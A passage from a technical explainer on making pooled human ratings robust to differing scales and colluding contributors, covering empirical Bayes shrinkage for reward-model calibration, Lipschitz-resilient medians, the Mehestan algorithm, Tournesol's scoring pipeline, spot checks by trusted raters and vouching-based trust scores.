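Here θ is either the slope or the offset, τ² is the variance of its true values between contributors, and *Vⱼ* is the sampling variance of the contributor's own estimate. The weight ω balances two sources of squared error. Noise in the contributor's own estimate adds ω²*Vⱼ*, and the difference between the contributor's true value and the population average adds (1 − ω)²τ². The sum is smallest when ω = τ²/(τ² + *Vⱼ*).

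*V* is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, so shrinkage pulls contributors with few ratings further toward the average. For offsets in PRISM, Raj estimates τ² at 115.7 and the noise in a single rating at 23.5 points. Someone with six ratings has *V* = 23.5²/6 = 92 and a weight of 0.56. With 50 ratings the weight is 0.91. If each person's own fit is 20 points above the average, shrinkage reduces the first person's offset to 11 points and the second's to 18.

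The developer doesn't know τ² in advance. Fitted slopes differ between people partly because their true slopes differ and partly because of sampling noise. PEBS therefore estimates τ² by subtracting the average *V* from the variance of the fitted slopes across contributors. If the result is negative, PEBS sets it to zero and gives everyone the population slope, which is the average of the contributors' fitted slopes, each weighted by 1/*V*.

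### How well PEBS predicted human ratings

Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 PRISM contributors by predicting ratings held out from the fits. The errors are root-mean-square, on the 0–100 scale.

| Calibration | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate slope and offset for each contributor | 23.73 |
| Separate fits with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Most of the improvement over the single fit came from fitting people separately, and shrinkage added 0.4 points. The offsets also accounted for most of the improvement. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 8.6% for the full method, and still helped after Raj scrambled the reward model's predictions. PEBS was therefore mainly estimating how generously each person rated. In a harder test, where Raj held out whole conversations, the gain fell to 5.9%. Shrinkage did worse than the single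 fit for contributors with about three ratings and did better only from five ratings on. Separate fits needed 20 ratings per contributor to match the single fit.

PEBS did not improve predictions of which of two answers a person would prefer. Accuracy was 68.34% with both the single fit and shrinkage, because multiplying by a positive slope and adding an offset never changes the order of a person's predicted ratings. Only measures that depend on the size of the gap between two predicted ratings can improve. On one of these, the Bradley–Terry loss, the average improved by 5.7%, but the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the average gain to a minority of contributors with unusual offsets, but an offset cancels out when one person compares two answers, so any gain on such pairs must have come from the slopes.

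The results carried over to some datasets better than others. On PluriHarms the error fell by 9.7%, but on replies in OASST2, an open conversation dataset, it fell by only 1.2%. On MultiPref, where people answered on a five-point scale, Raj's formula predicted an 18% gain, but the actual gain was 0.5%.

The worst failures came when Raj changed the language model underneath the reward model. These tests used HelpSteer 2, which doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five attributes as five raters. With reward models trained on coherence scores, PEBS reduced the error by 42% on Phi-3 but increased it by 110% on Yi-1.5-34B and 171% on Llama-3-8B. Predictions from the latter two models clustered in a narrow range, which makes a slope hard to estimate. Raj associates the narrow range with the failures but has not established that it caused them.

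PEBS comes from a single-author workshop paper. Its PRISM result held across several ways of splitting the data, but the failures mean a developer would have to test the method on their own ratings and reward model before relying on it.

### Corrupting the population's constants

Raj designed PEBS for honest people with different scales, but it uses the same population slope and τ² for everyone. It computes them with a weighted mean and an ordinary variance, both of which a few extreme values can distort.

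Suppose 990 honest contributors have 50 ratings each, and their true slopes average 10 with a variance of 26, close to Raj's estimate for PRISM. Each person's predicted rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Ten colluders, 1% of the total, give 0 to answers with a predicted reward of +1 and 100 to answers with a predicted reward of −1, so their slopes are −50. The table shows the effect on an honest contributor with only six ratings, assuming the estimate of rating noise stays at 23.5 points.

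| Case | Population slope | Estimated τ² | Weight on own slope | Typical error in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No colluders | 10.0 | 26 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Ten colluders with 50 ratings each | 9.4 | 61 | 0.40 | 4.9 |
| Ten colluders with 500 ratings each | 4.5 | 61 | 0.40 | 5.9 |
| Separate fits, no shrinkage | Not used | Not used | 1.00 | 9.6 |

The colluders' extreme slopes more than double τ² in both cases. The formula therefore greatly overstates how much contributors vary and gives more weight to each honest person's own noisy estimate. The number of ratings the colluders submit has more effect on the population slope. With ten times as many ratings as everyone else, 1% of contributors hold 9% of the weight and cut the population slope by more than half. The two distortions partly offset each other, because a larger τ² makes each person's estimated slope depend less on the corrupted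 average. A newcomer with no ratings is still assigned that average, a slope of 4.5.

Even in the worst of these cases, shrinkage does better than separate fits. Raj reports briefly that PEBS also had lower error than separate fits when he added adversarial contributors. This is a lenient test, because an attack that makes τ² very large only turns PEBS into separate fits. Comparing the result with PEBS on clean data would be a better measure of the harm these contributors cause.

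The slider's limits bound offsets but not slopes. Suppose one contributor in a thousand rates 50 answers whose predicted rewards take only two values, 0.01 apart, and gives 0 to the lower group and 100 to the higher. That person's fitted slope is 10,000, and the estimate of τ² rises to roughly 100,000. Every contributor's weight on their own slope is then above 0.99, so one person effectively removes slope shrinkage for everyone else. The population slope barely moves, because PEBS gives that person's imprecise slope almost no weight when estimating it. On PRISM, losing shrinkage of both slopes and offsets would raise the average error only from 23.33 to 23.73, although the error would rise more for people with few ratings.

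Colluders can also lower the estimate of τ² by making their fitted slopes all equal the honest mean. The estimate reaches zero once their share is τ²/(τ² + *V*), which is 22% if everyone has six ratings and 70% if everyone has 50. PEBS would then give every contributor the same slope, erasing real differences between them.

### Robust constants and their cost

A developer can replace the weighted mean with the median of the contributors' slopes, and estimate τ² by squaring the rescaled MAD of the slopes and subtracting the typical *V*. In the example with ten prolific colluders, the population slope is then about 9.9 instead of 4.5, and τ² is about 27 instead of 61. The single contributor with a slope of 10,000 has almost no effect.

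Using the median instead of the mean loses little precision in a large panel. With 1,000 contributors, the standard error of the population slope is about 0.19 for the mean and 0.24 for the median. With 20 contributors, the standard errors are 1.4 and 1.7, and the loss could matter.

An ordinary median gives everyone equal weight, however many ratings they gave, and in PRISM that number ranges from six to 144. Weighting the median by the number of ratings uses the data better but restores prolific colluders' 9% of the weight, and the population slope in the example falls to about 9.2. Capping the number of ratings that count towards anyone's weight is a reasonable compromise. Uneven panels also cause a problem for the MAD, because subtracting a typical *V* is accurate only if most people's slopes are about equally noisy. The developer can estimate τ² from contributors with plenty of ratings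 if the others use the scale in much the same way.

Using the MAD hurts honest people with unusual scales most. Suppose 90% of contributors have slopes with a standard deviation of 5 around the average, and the other 10%, who sincerely use the scale very differently, have slopes with a standard deviation of 20. The true variance across everyone is 62.5, but the MAD gives an estimate of about 30, so a person with six ratings would keep 25% of their own slope instead of 40%. Raj warns that even ordinary shrinkage can disadvantage under-represented groups if they supply fewer ratings, and recommends checking its effect on minority raters when unusual views matter to the decision. In his data, shrinkage helped 72% of contributors and hurt 28%.

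## Limiting what one contributor can change

Robust constants protect the common scale when few contributors are corrupted, but an individual item may have no honest raters. Tournesol lets contributors compare any YouTube videos, so a colluder can pick one that nobody else has judged. The median rating for that video is then the colluder's own, and the median's breakdown point of one half gives no protection because all of the video's ratings are corrupted. If the platform required at least five raters before scoring an item, colluders could meet the requirement with five accounts.

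Allouah and colleagues, who proved that individual rescaling can't work, instead propose limiting how far each contributor can move any item's score, regardless of who else has rated it.

### Lipschitz resilience

Let *Sᵢ* be the pooled score of item *i*. A pooling method has *Lipschitz resilience* with constant *L* if

$$\big|S_i(\text{all contributors}) - S_i(\text{all contributors except } j)\big| \le L$$

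for every item *i*, every contributor *j* and every possible set of ratings. The name comes from Lipschitz continuity, a mathematical limit on how fast a function can change. Removing colluders one at a time shows that *F* of them can shift a score by at most *F* × *L*. Someone who changes their ratings, rather than adding or withdrawing them, can shift it by up to 2*L*.

Unlike a breakdown point, this guarantee requires no assumption about what share of raters is corrupted. Three colluders can move a score by at most 3*L*, whether they are the item's only raters or three among thousands.

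If ratings are unbounded, one contributor can move the mean by any amount. A bounded slider limits each rating, but if an item has only one rater, that person can still set its mean anywhere on the slider.

The median also fails to limit one contributor's influence, even in a large crowd. In the earlier example of 101 people with polarised opinions, one contributor moved the median by 80 points. A wider gap between the two camps would have allowed a bigger change, so no fixed *L* bounds the change in every case.

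### The quadratically regularised median

The ordinary median is the value *z* with the smallest total distance to all the reports. Allouah and colleagues add a penalty for distance from zero:

$$\mathrm{QRMed}_L = \arg\min_{z}\left[\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_{n}|z-\theta_n|\right]$$

where θ*ₙ* is contributor *n*'s report. At the minimum, the slope of the expression in brackets is zero, which gives

$$\frac{z}{L} = (\text{reports above } z) - (\text{reports below } z)$$

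The equation describes a tug-of-war. Each contributor pulls the score towards their own report with a force of 1, however far away that report is. A spring pulls the score back towards zero with a force of *z*/*L*. (If the score lands exactly on someone's report, that person's pull can take any value between −1 and 1.)

With *L* = 0.1, a lone contributor can pull an empty item's score only to 0.1, because the spring's force there is already 1, the most that one contributor can exert. Reporting 1,000 instead of 1 makes no difference. The same reasoning proves the general guarantee. The slope of the expression rises by at least 1/*L* per unit of *z*, and one extra contributor changes the slope by at most 1, so the minimum moves by at most *L*.

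Suppose eight honest contributors report 1 and two colluders report −10. Each contributor can move the score by at most 0.1 from zero, so the honest contributors raise it by 0.8, the colluders lower it by 0.2, and the result is 0.6. The ordinary median would be 1 and the mean −1.2. The colluders cause half of the 0.4-point error, and the limit itself causes the other half, because the eight honest reports alone would give only 0.8. Reaching 1 takes ten unanimous contributors, or twelve if two colluders oppose them.

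Any method that limits how far each person can move a score will sometimes fail to return a value that everyone agrees on. If an unrated item has a score of zero and each person can move it by at most *L*, then *n* people can't raise it above *nL*, even if they all sincerely agree on a higher value. *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (2026), which extends the method to data such as probability distributions, describes this loss of exactness as the tradeoff for such strong robustness.

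The pull towards zero matters less as more people rate an item. The forces balance when the share of reports below the score is ½ − *z*/(2*Ln*). With *L* = 0.1, a score of 1 is at the 45th percentile of reports for 100 contributors and the 49.5th for 1,000.

Regularising the median also prevents sudden jumps when opinion is polarised. Suppose 51 people report −1 and 50 report 1. If one of the 51 switches to 1, the ordinary median jumps from −1 to 1, while the regularised median moves from −0.1 to 0.1. Like the mean, the regularised median then gives a score near the middle that nobody chose.

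Before using this method on a slider, the developer must choose which rating counts as zero. Suppose it is 50 and *L* is 2 points. The eight honest ratings in the running example then give a regularised median of 60, and adding the two colluders' ratings of 100 raises it to 61. The ordinary median also rises by one point, from 62.5 to 63.5, and is more accurate both with and without the colluders. The regularised median is worth the loss of accuracy on items with few honest raters.

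*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar penalty in a model that learns scores from ratings and comparisons together. Its guarantee limits the effect of adding or removing one rating or comparison, not the total effect of one contributor, so the limit for someone who supplies 500 ratings is 500 times the limit for someone who supplies one. In the simplest version of the model, the limit per rating or comparison is 4σ²*R*, where *R* is the largest report allowed and σ² is the variance assumed for the scores before any data are included. Halving σ² halves the limit, but it also pulls scores more strongly towards zero and makes the model fit the data less closely.

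### A mean with a growing limit

To put contributors on a common scale, Allouah and colleagues need an estimate that is exact when everyone is honest. The regularised median would pull each contributor's scaling factor towards its default by a different amount, so the corrected scales would not quite match. They therefore designed the *Lipschitz-robustified mean*:

$$\mathrm{LRMean}_L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\mathrm{clip}\left(\theta_n;\; c,\; \frac{LN}{4}\right), \qquad c = \mathrm{QRMed}_{L/4}$$

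Clipping only affects reports that are more than *LN*/4 from the centre *c*, where *N* is the number of reports, and moves them to that distance. The limit can grow with *N* because each person's share of the average shrinks at the same rate. When one contributor leaves, the centre and the clipping distance each change by at most *L*/4. Removing that person's clipped report changes the average by at most *L*/2, so the three effects add up to at most *L*.

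If all reports lie between −Δ and Δ and there are at least 8Δ/*L* of them, the result equals the ordinary mean. The developer doesn't need to know Δ. The table extends the earlier example, with 80% of contributors reporting 1, the other 20% reporting −10, and *L* = 0.1.

| Contributors | Mean | Regularised median | Lipschitz-robustified mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 100 | −1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
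| 1,000 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.2 |

As the crowd grows, the regularised median approaches the honest answer, while the robustified mean approaches the corrupted one. The guarantee allows 200 colluders to move the score by up to 20 points, so it still holds when they move it by 2.2. Lipschitz resilience protects well against a few colluders but can allow a large distortion if their share stays the same as the platform grows.

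### How Mehestan finds a common scale

Allouah and colleagues combine the two estimators in an algorithm called Mehestan. It has four steps.

1. *Local normalisation.* Apply min–max normalisation to each contributor's ratings.
2. *Scaling.* For each pair of contributors *n* and *m* who both distinguished between at least two of the same items, compare the gaps they left between those items. With θ̃ for a normalised rating and *C* for the set of shared item pairs, the comparison is

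$$s_{nm} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(a,b)\in C}\frac{|\tilde\theta_{ma}-\tilde\theta_{mb}|}{|\tilde\theta_{na}-\tilde\theta_{nb}|}$$

Each *s* acts as *m*'s vote on how much to stretch *n*'s ratings. The robustified mean combines these votes into one scaling factor for *n*, which defaults to 1 if there are no votes.

3. *Translation.* For each pair of contributors with at least one item in common, compute the average difference between their stretched ratings on the shared items. The robustified mean combines these differences into one shift for each contributor.
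4. *Aggregation.* Apply each contributor's scaling factor and shift, then take the regularised median of the results for each item.

The paper illustrates the problem with four items whose true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the contributors rate the first three items and report scores one point too low. The other half rate the last three and report twice the true score plus two. The table shows each step of the algorithm for each group, assuming there are enough contributors for both estimators to be exact.

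| Contributors | Ratings reported | After step 1 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half (items 1, 2, 3) | −3, −2, 0 | 0, 1/3, 1 | −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 |
| Second half (items 2, 3, 4) | 0, 4, 6 | 0, 2/3, 1 | 1/6, 5/6, 7/6 |

After step 1, the groups disagree about items 2 and 3. Averaging at that point would give the four items scores of 0, 1/6, 5/6 and 1. The middle gap would then be four times as large as each outer gap, instead of twice as large.

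Both groups have a gap of 2/3 between items 2 and 3, so every scaling factor in this example is 1. Step 2 would change the ratings of a contributor who had rated only those two items, because local normalisation would have stretched their gap to 1 and everyone else would vote to shrink it to 2/3.

In step 3, the second group's normalised ratings of the shared items are 1/3 lower than the first group's. Half of all contributors therefore vote to move the first group down by 1/3, and the other half vote to leave it in place, so it moves down by 1/6. The second group moves up by 1/6. The final scores are −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6, which are the true scores divided by three, plus a half.

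### What the theorem guarantees

Mehestan is Lipschitz-resilient with constant *L* for any data. It runs each estimator at *L*/7 because a corrupted contributor can affect a score in several ways. The contributor can move other people's scaling factors by up to *L*/7. Those changes affect the differences between people in step 3 and, together with the contributor's own votes, can move a shift by up to 5*L*/7. An honest person's adjusted rating can therefore move by up to 6*L*/7, and the contributor's own pull in step 4 adds up to *L*/7, for a total of *L*.

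The theorem's second part covers accuracy. Mehestan achieves sparse unanimity, the recovery of honest contributors' shared scores that individual rescaling can't guarantee, once each item has

$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest non-zero gap}}\right)^2$$

raters. In the example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so *L* = 0.1 requires 80 × 16 = 1,280 raters for each item.

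This figure appears too low as a general guarantee. The proof relies on the robustified mean being exact, but applies that result with a constant of *L*, while the algorithm uses *L*/7. Correcting this raises the figure to 8,960 raters. Far fewer are enough in the arrangement shown in the table, however. With 82 people in each half, items 1 and 4 have 82 raters each, the middle items have 164, and the scores are exactly right.

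With too few raters, Mehestan can rank items in the wrong order even if everyone is honest. If each half has only eight people, item 4 scores 0.11 and item 3 scores 0.23. Item 4 is better, but only eight raters pull its score up, compared with sixteen for item 3. A developer who chooses a small *L* therefore rewards items for having many raters as well as for being good.

Together, the two parts of the theorem don't guarantee accuracy when colluders are present. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient algorithm can be guaranteed to recover preferences that only a majority of active contributors share. Sincere disagreement can also cause errors in the scaling step. If one person finds two items nearly equal and everyone else finds them far apart, the algorithm treats this as a difference in how that person uses the scale and stretches their ratings.

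A colluder can exploit this by rating only two items, chosen because an honest contributor rated them almost the same, say 0.50 and 0.55 after normalisation. The colluder's own ratings differ by 1, so they vote to stretch the honest contributor's ratings by a factor of 20. Suppose a tenth of the contributors do this, the rest vote for a factor of 1, and *L* is 0.1. With 100 contributors, clipping keeps the scaling factor down to 1.04. With 10,000, clipping no longer affects the votes, and the factor is 2.9. Shrinking someone's ratings is harder because no vote can be below zero, so the same tenth could reduce the factor only to about 0.9. However much colluders stretch one person's ratings, that person still pulls each item's final score with a force of only 1.

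### Tests on simulated contributors

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan with 150 simulated contributors and 300 items. They drew the true scores from a normal distribution and gave each honest contributor a random positive slope and a random offset. Honest contributors otherwise agreed perfectly and made no errors, which made the test much easier than one with real data. Each rated any given item with a fixed probability, the *density*. To imitate people who see different parts of the collection, the researchers deleted the ratings that half the contributors gave to the best 20% of items and the ratings that the other half gave to the worst 20%.

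They compared Mehestan at *L* = 0.1, Mehestan with no limit on influence, a plain median for each item, and a median after min–max normalisation. For each method, they measured the correlation between pooled and true scores and averaged it over 20 runs.

Without malicious contributors, Mehestan recovered the scores well once the density was high enough. Min–max normalisation followed by a median did not, even at higher densities, and the plain median failed throughout. At the lowest densities, min–max and median did better than Mehestan, because few contributors had rated two of the same items and Mehestan had little data for estimating scales. A developer with very sparse data could therefore lose accuracy by using the more elaborate method. Setting *L* to 0.1 instead of removing the limit reduced accuracy only slightly.

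In the attack test, the malicious contributors all rated every item and submitted identical sets of random scores. At a density of 0.1, honest contributors rated only about 8% of items, so malicious contributors supplied half the ratings on an average item once they made up 7.4% of all contributors. Mehestan with *L* = 0.1 performed better under this attack than the version without a limit, which did poorly. The attack was unsophisticated, because random scores aren't chosen to exploit the scaling step or to promote a particular item.

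In further simulations, the researchers drew true scores from a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional extreme values. All the methods performed worse, but min–max and median declined much more than Mehestan. Under min–max normalisation, an extreme rating squeezes a contributor's other ratings together, and comparing contributors with each other can undo some of this.

### Tournesol's reference group

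Tournesol has used an adapted form of Mehestan since September 2023 as part of Solidago, the software that computes its scores. The original algorithm compares every contributor with every other, which means about 50 million pairs for 10,000 contributors. In the worst case, its running time grows with the square of both the number of contributors and the number of items. Tournesol's server had a four-core processor, and most users were not active enough for Mehestan's accuracy theorem to apply.

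Hoang and colleagues therefore use a reference group. Solidago selects up to 100 contributors who have compared the most videos, from among those with a trust score of at least 0.1 out of 1. It puts them on a common scale first and then fits everyone else to them. This reduces the number of contributor pairs to compare from 50 million to about a million.

Solidago skips the min–max step because learning each person's scores from comparisons already gives those scores a reasonable spread. It estimates the relative scale of two people with a regularised median over their shared pairs of videos, whereas Mehestan uses an average. It also uses a pair only if each person's scores for the two videos differ by at least twice the scores' combined uncertainty. A colluder can therefore no longer get a large vote by choosing two videos that somebody rated almost the same.

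The reference group should make scaling more accurate, because very active people have more videos in common with everyone else. It also prevents new or untrusted accounts outside the group from affecting how Solidago stretches or shifts anyone else's scores.

However, the reference group concentrates influence. If 20 colluders among 10,000 contributors reach the minimum trust score and compare enough videos to enter it, they make up 20% of the group but only 0.2% of all contributors. Contributors can also deliberately raise the number of comparisons they have made.

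Selecting a reference group also makes Lipschitz resilience harder to achieve. If one member leaves, the next most active contributor replaces them, so the reference loses one person's data and gains another's. Allouah and colleagues warn that methods with a selected reference set usually lose Lipschitz resilience because a small change in the data can abruptly change who or what is in the set. Each estimator within Solidago has its own guarantee, but Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved one for the whole system.

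The simulations don't test the selection either, because they had only 30 users and the limit of 100 never excluded anyone. In one simulation, users preferred to judge good items, which made the pooled scores less accurate, especially when *L* was small in the scaling step. A small *L* in that step prevents colluders from distorting the scales, but it also prevents the algorithm from correcting the scales.

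### From scaled scores to recommendations

After scaling, Solidago sets the two constants for the whole platform. It finds the zero point with a *regularised quantile*, which works like the regularised median but targets another percentile, here the 15th. For the spread, it measures how far each score lies from the regularised median of all scores, then takes the regularised 90th percentile of those distances. Hoang and colleagues chose such a high percentile because many scaled scores lay more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. To keep prolific contributors from dominating the spread, Solidago weights each score in inverse proportion to the number of videos its contributor compared.

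Pulling a spread towards zero could be dangerous because the platform divides by the result. The pull is negligible with thousands of contributors, but for smaller groups, Hoang and colleagues define an alternative that pulls the spread towards a preset positive value.

The last pooling step also allows for uncertainty in each contributor's scores. A contributor with a score of *x* and an uncertainty of Δ pulls the pooled score *m* with a force proportional to

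$$\frac{|m-x|}{\sqrt{\Delta^2+(m-x)^2}}$$

When the pooled score is one Δ away from the contributor's own, the pull is 71% of its full strength. At a tenth of that distance it is 10%, and it approaches 100% as the distance grows. Someone who has made few comparisons involving a video therefore has little effect on its score unless the pooled score is well outside the range they consider plausible. The pull never exceeds its full strength, so the Lipschitz guarantee still holds for this step.

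Solidago targets the 20th percentile of contributors' scores for each video, with *L* = 0.1. Hoang and colleagues wanted to favour videos that nearly everyone thinks are good over videos that half the community loves and half dislikes. To reach that percentile, each contributor whose score is below the pooled score must pull it down four times as hard as each contributor above it pulls it up. The formula printed in the paper reverses these strengths, so it would select the 80th percentile. When the researchers varied the percentile on 484 widely compared videos, those that fell furthest in the ranking were political or dealt with polarising subjects such as eating meat.

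This choice gives minorities far more influence than a median does. In the earlier example of the religious custom, the median is 80, but the 20th percentile is 20, the minority's rating. Colluders who want to suppress a good video gain the same advantage, since when a video has many raters, colluders need to make up only about a fifth of the raters to lower its score.

Promoting a video takes more people. Solidago converts a pooled score *x* to a displayed score of 100*x*/√(1 + *x*²), and Tournesol recommends only videos with a displayed score of at least 20. Two contributors can raise *x* to at most 0.2, a displayed score of 19.6, so Hoang and colleagues conclude that a recommendation needs at least three contributors. They assume that each contributor can pull the score up with full strength. If upward pulls have only a quarter of that strength, as they must when scores are pooled at the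 20th percentile, a recommendation needs at least nine.

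## Trusted contributors, spot checks and fake accounts

Someone who runs a thousand accounts can easily meet a requirement for nine contributors. Most of the methods described so far are *symmetric*, meaning that the result stays the same if two contributors swap all their ratings. A symmetric rule can limit the harm each account does, but it can't identify the honest side once colluders supply half of the ratings. To do that, the developer needs information from outside the ratings.

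### The one-half limit and two ways around it

Suppose 100 contributors judge ten answers. Fifty honest people call answers 1 to 5 good and 6 to 10 bad, and fifty colluders report the opposite. If the two groups swapped ratings, the developer would still have the same hundred sets of ratings, so a symmetric rule, which ignores who submitted which set, would give the same result in both cases even though it can be right in at most one.

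Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) point out in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that smaller honest groups face the same problem. Colluders can copy the honest group's pattern of ratings but shuffle the items. If a quarter of contributors are honest, the colluders can make three shuffled copies, each as large and as consistent as the original. A majority can also be wrong without collusion. Zeng and Shen (2023) mention in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* a survey in which more than 60% of respondents were confident that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

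*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes two ways around the limit. In *list-decodable learning*, the developer accepts a short list of answers with a guarantee that at least one is nearly right. In the *semi-verified model*, the developer also has a few data points known to come from the honest source and uses them to choose from the list. Choosing among *m* candidates takes on the order of log *m* verified points. With four equally large groups, two error-free yes-or-no judgements would be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining groups.

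A short list is possible because the data can contain only a few clusters as large as the honest one. False data that differ a lot from the honest data form separate clusters, and false data that resemble the honest data shift the answer only a little. If honest ratings have a standard deviation of σ and a share α of contributors is honest, the best answer on the list has an error of order σ/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors.

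A developer with trusted raters doesn't need the crowd to estimate a single score. The average of 100 trusted ratings has a standard error of σ/10, where σ is the standard deviation of one rating. The crowd becomes useful when there are many scores to estimate. Suppose each trusted person rates all of 1,000 items, with independent normal errors. It then takes about 4,000 trusted people to reduce the combined error across all the items (the square root of the summed squares) to σ/2. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) proves that with an untrusted crowd, the number of trusted people need not grow with the number of items. If a quarter of the crowd is honest and the theorem's unspecified constants equal 1, about 31 trusted people are enough. But the same assumptions require a crowd of roughly 10⁹⁴⁷ people, so the result shows what is possible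 in principle but doesn't provide a practical method.

### A manager who rates a few items

Steinhardt and colleagues apply the idea to crowdsourced ratings. In their model, *n* contributors each rate a few randomly chosen items on a scale from 0 to 1. At least a share α of them are reliable, and α may be well below one half. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave. A manager also rates a few items, and the goal is to find the items the manager would rate highest, say the top fifth.

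Let *q* be the fraction of items to select and δ the tolerated error, meaning that the selected items may be worse than the true best ones by δ on average. With 99% probability, the method succeeds if the number of ratings per contributor, *k*, and the number by the manager, *k*₀, are at least of the order of

$$k \approx \frac{1}{q\,\alpha^3\,\delta^4}, \qquad k_0 \approx \frac{\log\big(1/(\alpha q \delta)\big)}{q\,\delta^2}$$

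Neither each contributor's work nor the manager's grows with the size of the collection, provided there are about as many contributors as items. Halving the share of reliable contributors multiplies each contributor's work by 8, and halving the tolerated error multiplies it by 16. Halving the tolerated error also roughly quadruples the manager's work, which hardly changes with the share of reliable contributors.

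These are growth rates, and the actual numbers are discouragingly high. With α = 0.4, *q* = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, each contributor would have to rate about 780,000 items and the manager about 2,400. Steinhardt and colleagues think their figure for contributors is probably higher than necessary. They suggest that a better analysis might reach a formula that gives about 460 ratings per contributor in this example, but they have not proved it.

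The algorithm has three steps:

1. Arrange the ratings in a table with a row for each contributor and a column for each item. For each row, choose a top fifth of items that fits the contributor's ratings, while keeping the whole table simple enough to consist of a few repeated patterns. (The technical constraint is on the table's *nuclear norm*, a stand-in for the number of distinct patterns.)
2. Have the manager rate randomly chosen items, and score each row by how highly the manager rated the items selected in it.
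3. Average the best-scoring rows, as many as there are reliable contributors, and convert the average into a single selection.

The first step works because reliable contributors roughly agree, so their rows follow one pattern. At most 1/α separate patterns can be that common, and the manager's ratings show which to use. Two contributors will almost never have rated the same item, so the algorithm has to find the patterns in the whole table at once instead of comparing contributors directly.

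Giving every row the same number of selections also blocks a simple attack. Without this rule, if only 10% of items are good, an honest contributor would rate few items highly, while a spammer could gain more influence by giving half of all items the top rating.

Many projects already check contributors with *gold questions*, which have known answers. Steinhardt and colleagues object that such questions don't suit open-ended tasks with several good answers, and that students grading each other's work might collude. In their method, the manager rates the sample after everyone else has finished, so colluders can't adapt to it.

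Reliable contributors can use a different scale from the manager's, as long as they prefer, on average, the items that the manager considers clearly better. Someone who matches the manager's good-or-bad verdict 60% of the time still qualifies, but the error bound for a panel of such people is three times as large as for a panel whose ratings average out to the manager's. Reducing the bound to the same level takes 3⁴ = 81 times as many ratings from each person.

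The guarantee covers average quality, so it offers little protection against an attack on one item. Suppose a developer selects 2,000 answers out of 10,000 with a tolerated error of 0.1. The guarantee would still hold if 200 worthless answers had replaced 200 perfect ones. If the manager checks 200 of the 10,000 answers at random, there is a 2% chance that they include the one a colluder is promoting.

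### How small the reliable group can be

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, work out how small a reliable group can be if the crowd is large enough. Each contributor judges *r* random items as good or bad, so there are 2ʳ possible sets of answers for those items. To hide the correct set, colluders have to make all the sets equally common. They can't do so if reliable people alone submit the correct set more than 1/2ʳ of the time. A reliable person with an error rate of *p* gets all *r* answers right with probability (1 − *p*)ʳ, so the condition is

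$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}$$

If each contributor makes ten judgements and the reliable ones make no errors, the share of reliable contributors must exceed 1 in 1,024. This threshold rises to 1 in 357 if reliable contributors are wrong 10% of the time, and to about 1 in 29 if they are wrong 30% of the time. Above the threshold, a few verified judgements are enough to identify nearly all the correct answers, and the number needed doesn't depend on the number of items. At or below it, colluders can make the data completely uninformative.

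The method needs enough contributors for every group of *r* items to have many raters, where *r* is the number of items each contributor judges. With 1,000 items and ten judgements per contributor, that takes more than 10³⁰ people. With two judgements per contributor, it still takes about a million, and more than a quarter of them must be reliable.

Zeng and Shen's method needs far fewer people, but its reliable contributors must be almost perfect. It trains a classifier from crowd labels with help from an expert who is always right. Suppose 20% of contributors are reliable and make errors 1% of the time. Then at most about 80% of contributors can be wrong about an item, so a label must be right if a much larger share agree on it. The algorithm accepts a label only if at least about 95% agree, which leaves room for sampling error. Otherwise, the expert labels the item, and the algorithm removes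 everyone who gave the wrong label, including any colluders, and starts again.

Reliable people also leave whenever they make a mistake on a checked item. The method works only if colluders leave faster, so Zeng and Shen require reliable people's error rate to be below α/16, which is 1.25% in this example. Under the algorithm's update rule, reliable people then make up over 70% of those remaining after at most 40 restarts, each of which uses one expert label. An earlier version of the method required reliable people to make no errors.

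An error rate of 1.25% is plausible for questions of fact, but preference judgements are far less consistent. The four careful students in Zhao and colleagues' study often agreed little better than chance on open-ended questions. This pruning rule would also remove a contributor for a single sincere disagreement in a spot check, which is harsher than any of the outlier filters.

### Vouching for accounts

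Spot checks examine what contributors say. Solidago, Tournesol's scoring software, instead limits the weight of accounts that may not belong to separate people. It first gives a trust score of 1 to each *pretrusted* contributor, meaning anyone who has passed Tournesol's email check. Contributors can then vouch for other people they believe are genuine.

If every vouch counted in full, one dishonest person could vouch for any number of fake accounts. If contributors instead divided a fixed amount of trust among everyone they vouched for, a second vouch would halve the value of the first, and people would hesitate to vouch. To avoid both problems, Hoang and colleagues add a *sink*, an imaginary account that automatically receives the equivalent of five vouches from everyone, and the trust given to it disappears.

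A contributor *u* has the trust score

$$\text{trust}_u = \min\left\{\text{pretrust}_u + \beta\sum_{v}\frac{\text{trust}_v}{5+n_v},\; 1\right\}$$

where the sum covers everyone who vouched for *u*, and *nᵥ* is the number of people that *v* has vouched for. The decay factor β is 0.8, so trust weakens with each step away from the pretrusted group. Clipping at 1 stops popular contributors from accumulating more trust than anyone else.

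Someone with a trust score of 1 who vouches for one person gives that person 0.8/6 = 0.13. If they also vouch for a second person, each receives 0.11, so the first loses only 14%. If they vouch for 1,000 accounts, each account receives about 0.0008, and together the accounts receive about 0.8.

The fake accounts can vouch for more fake accounts, and those for others. At each step, the total shrinks to 0.8 of the previous one or less, so a contributor with a trust score of 1 can create at most

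$$\beta + \beta^2 + \beta^3 + \dots = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} = 4$$

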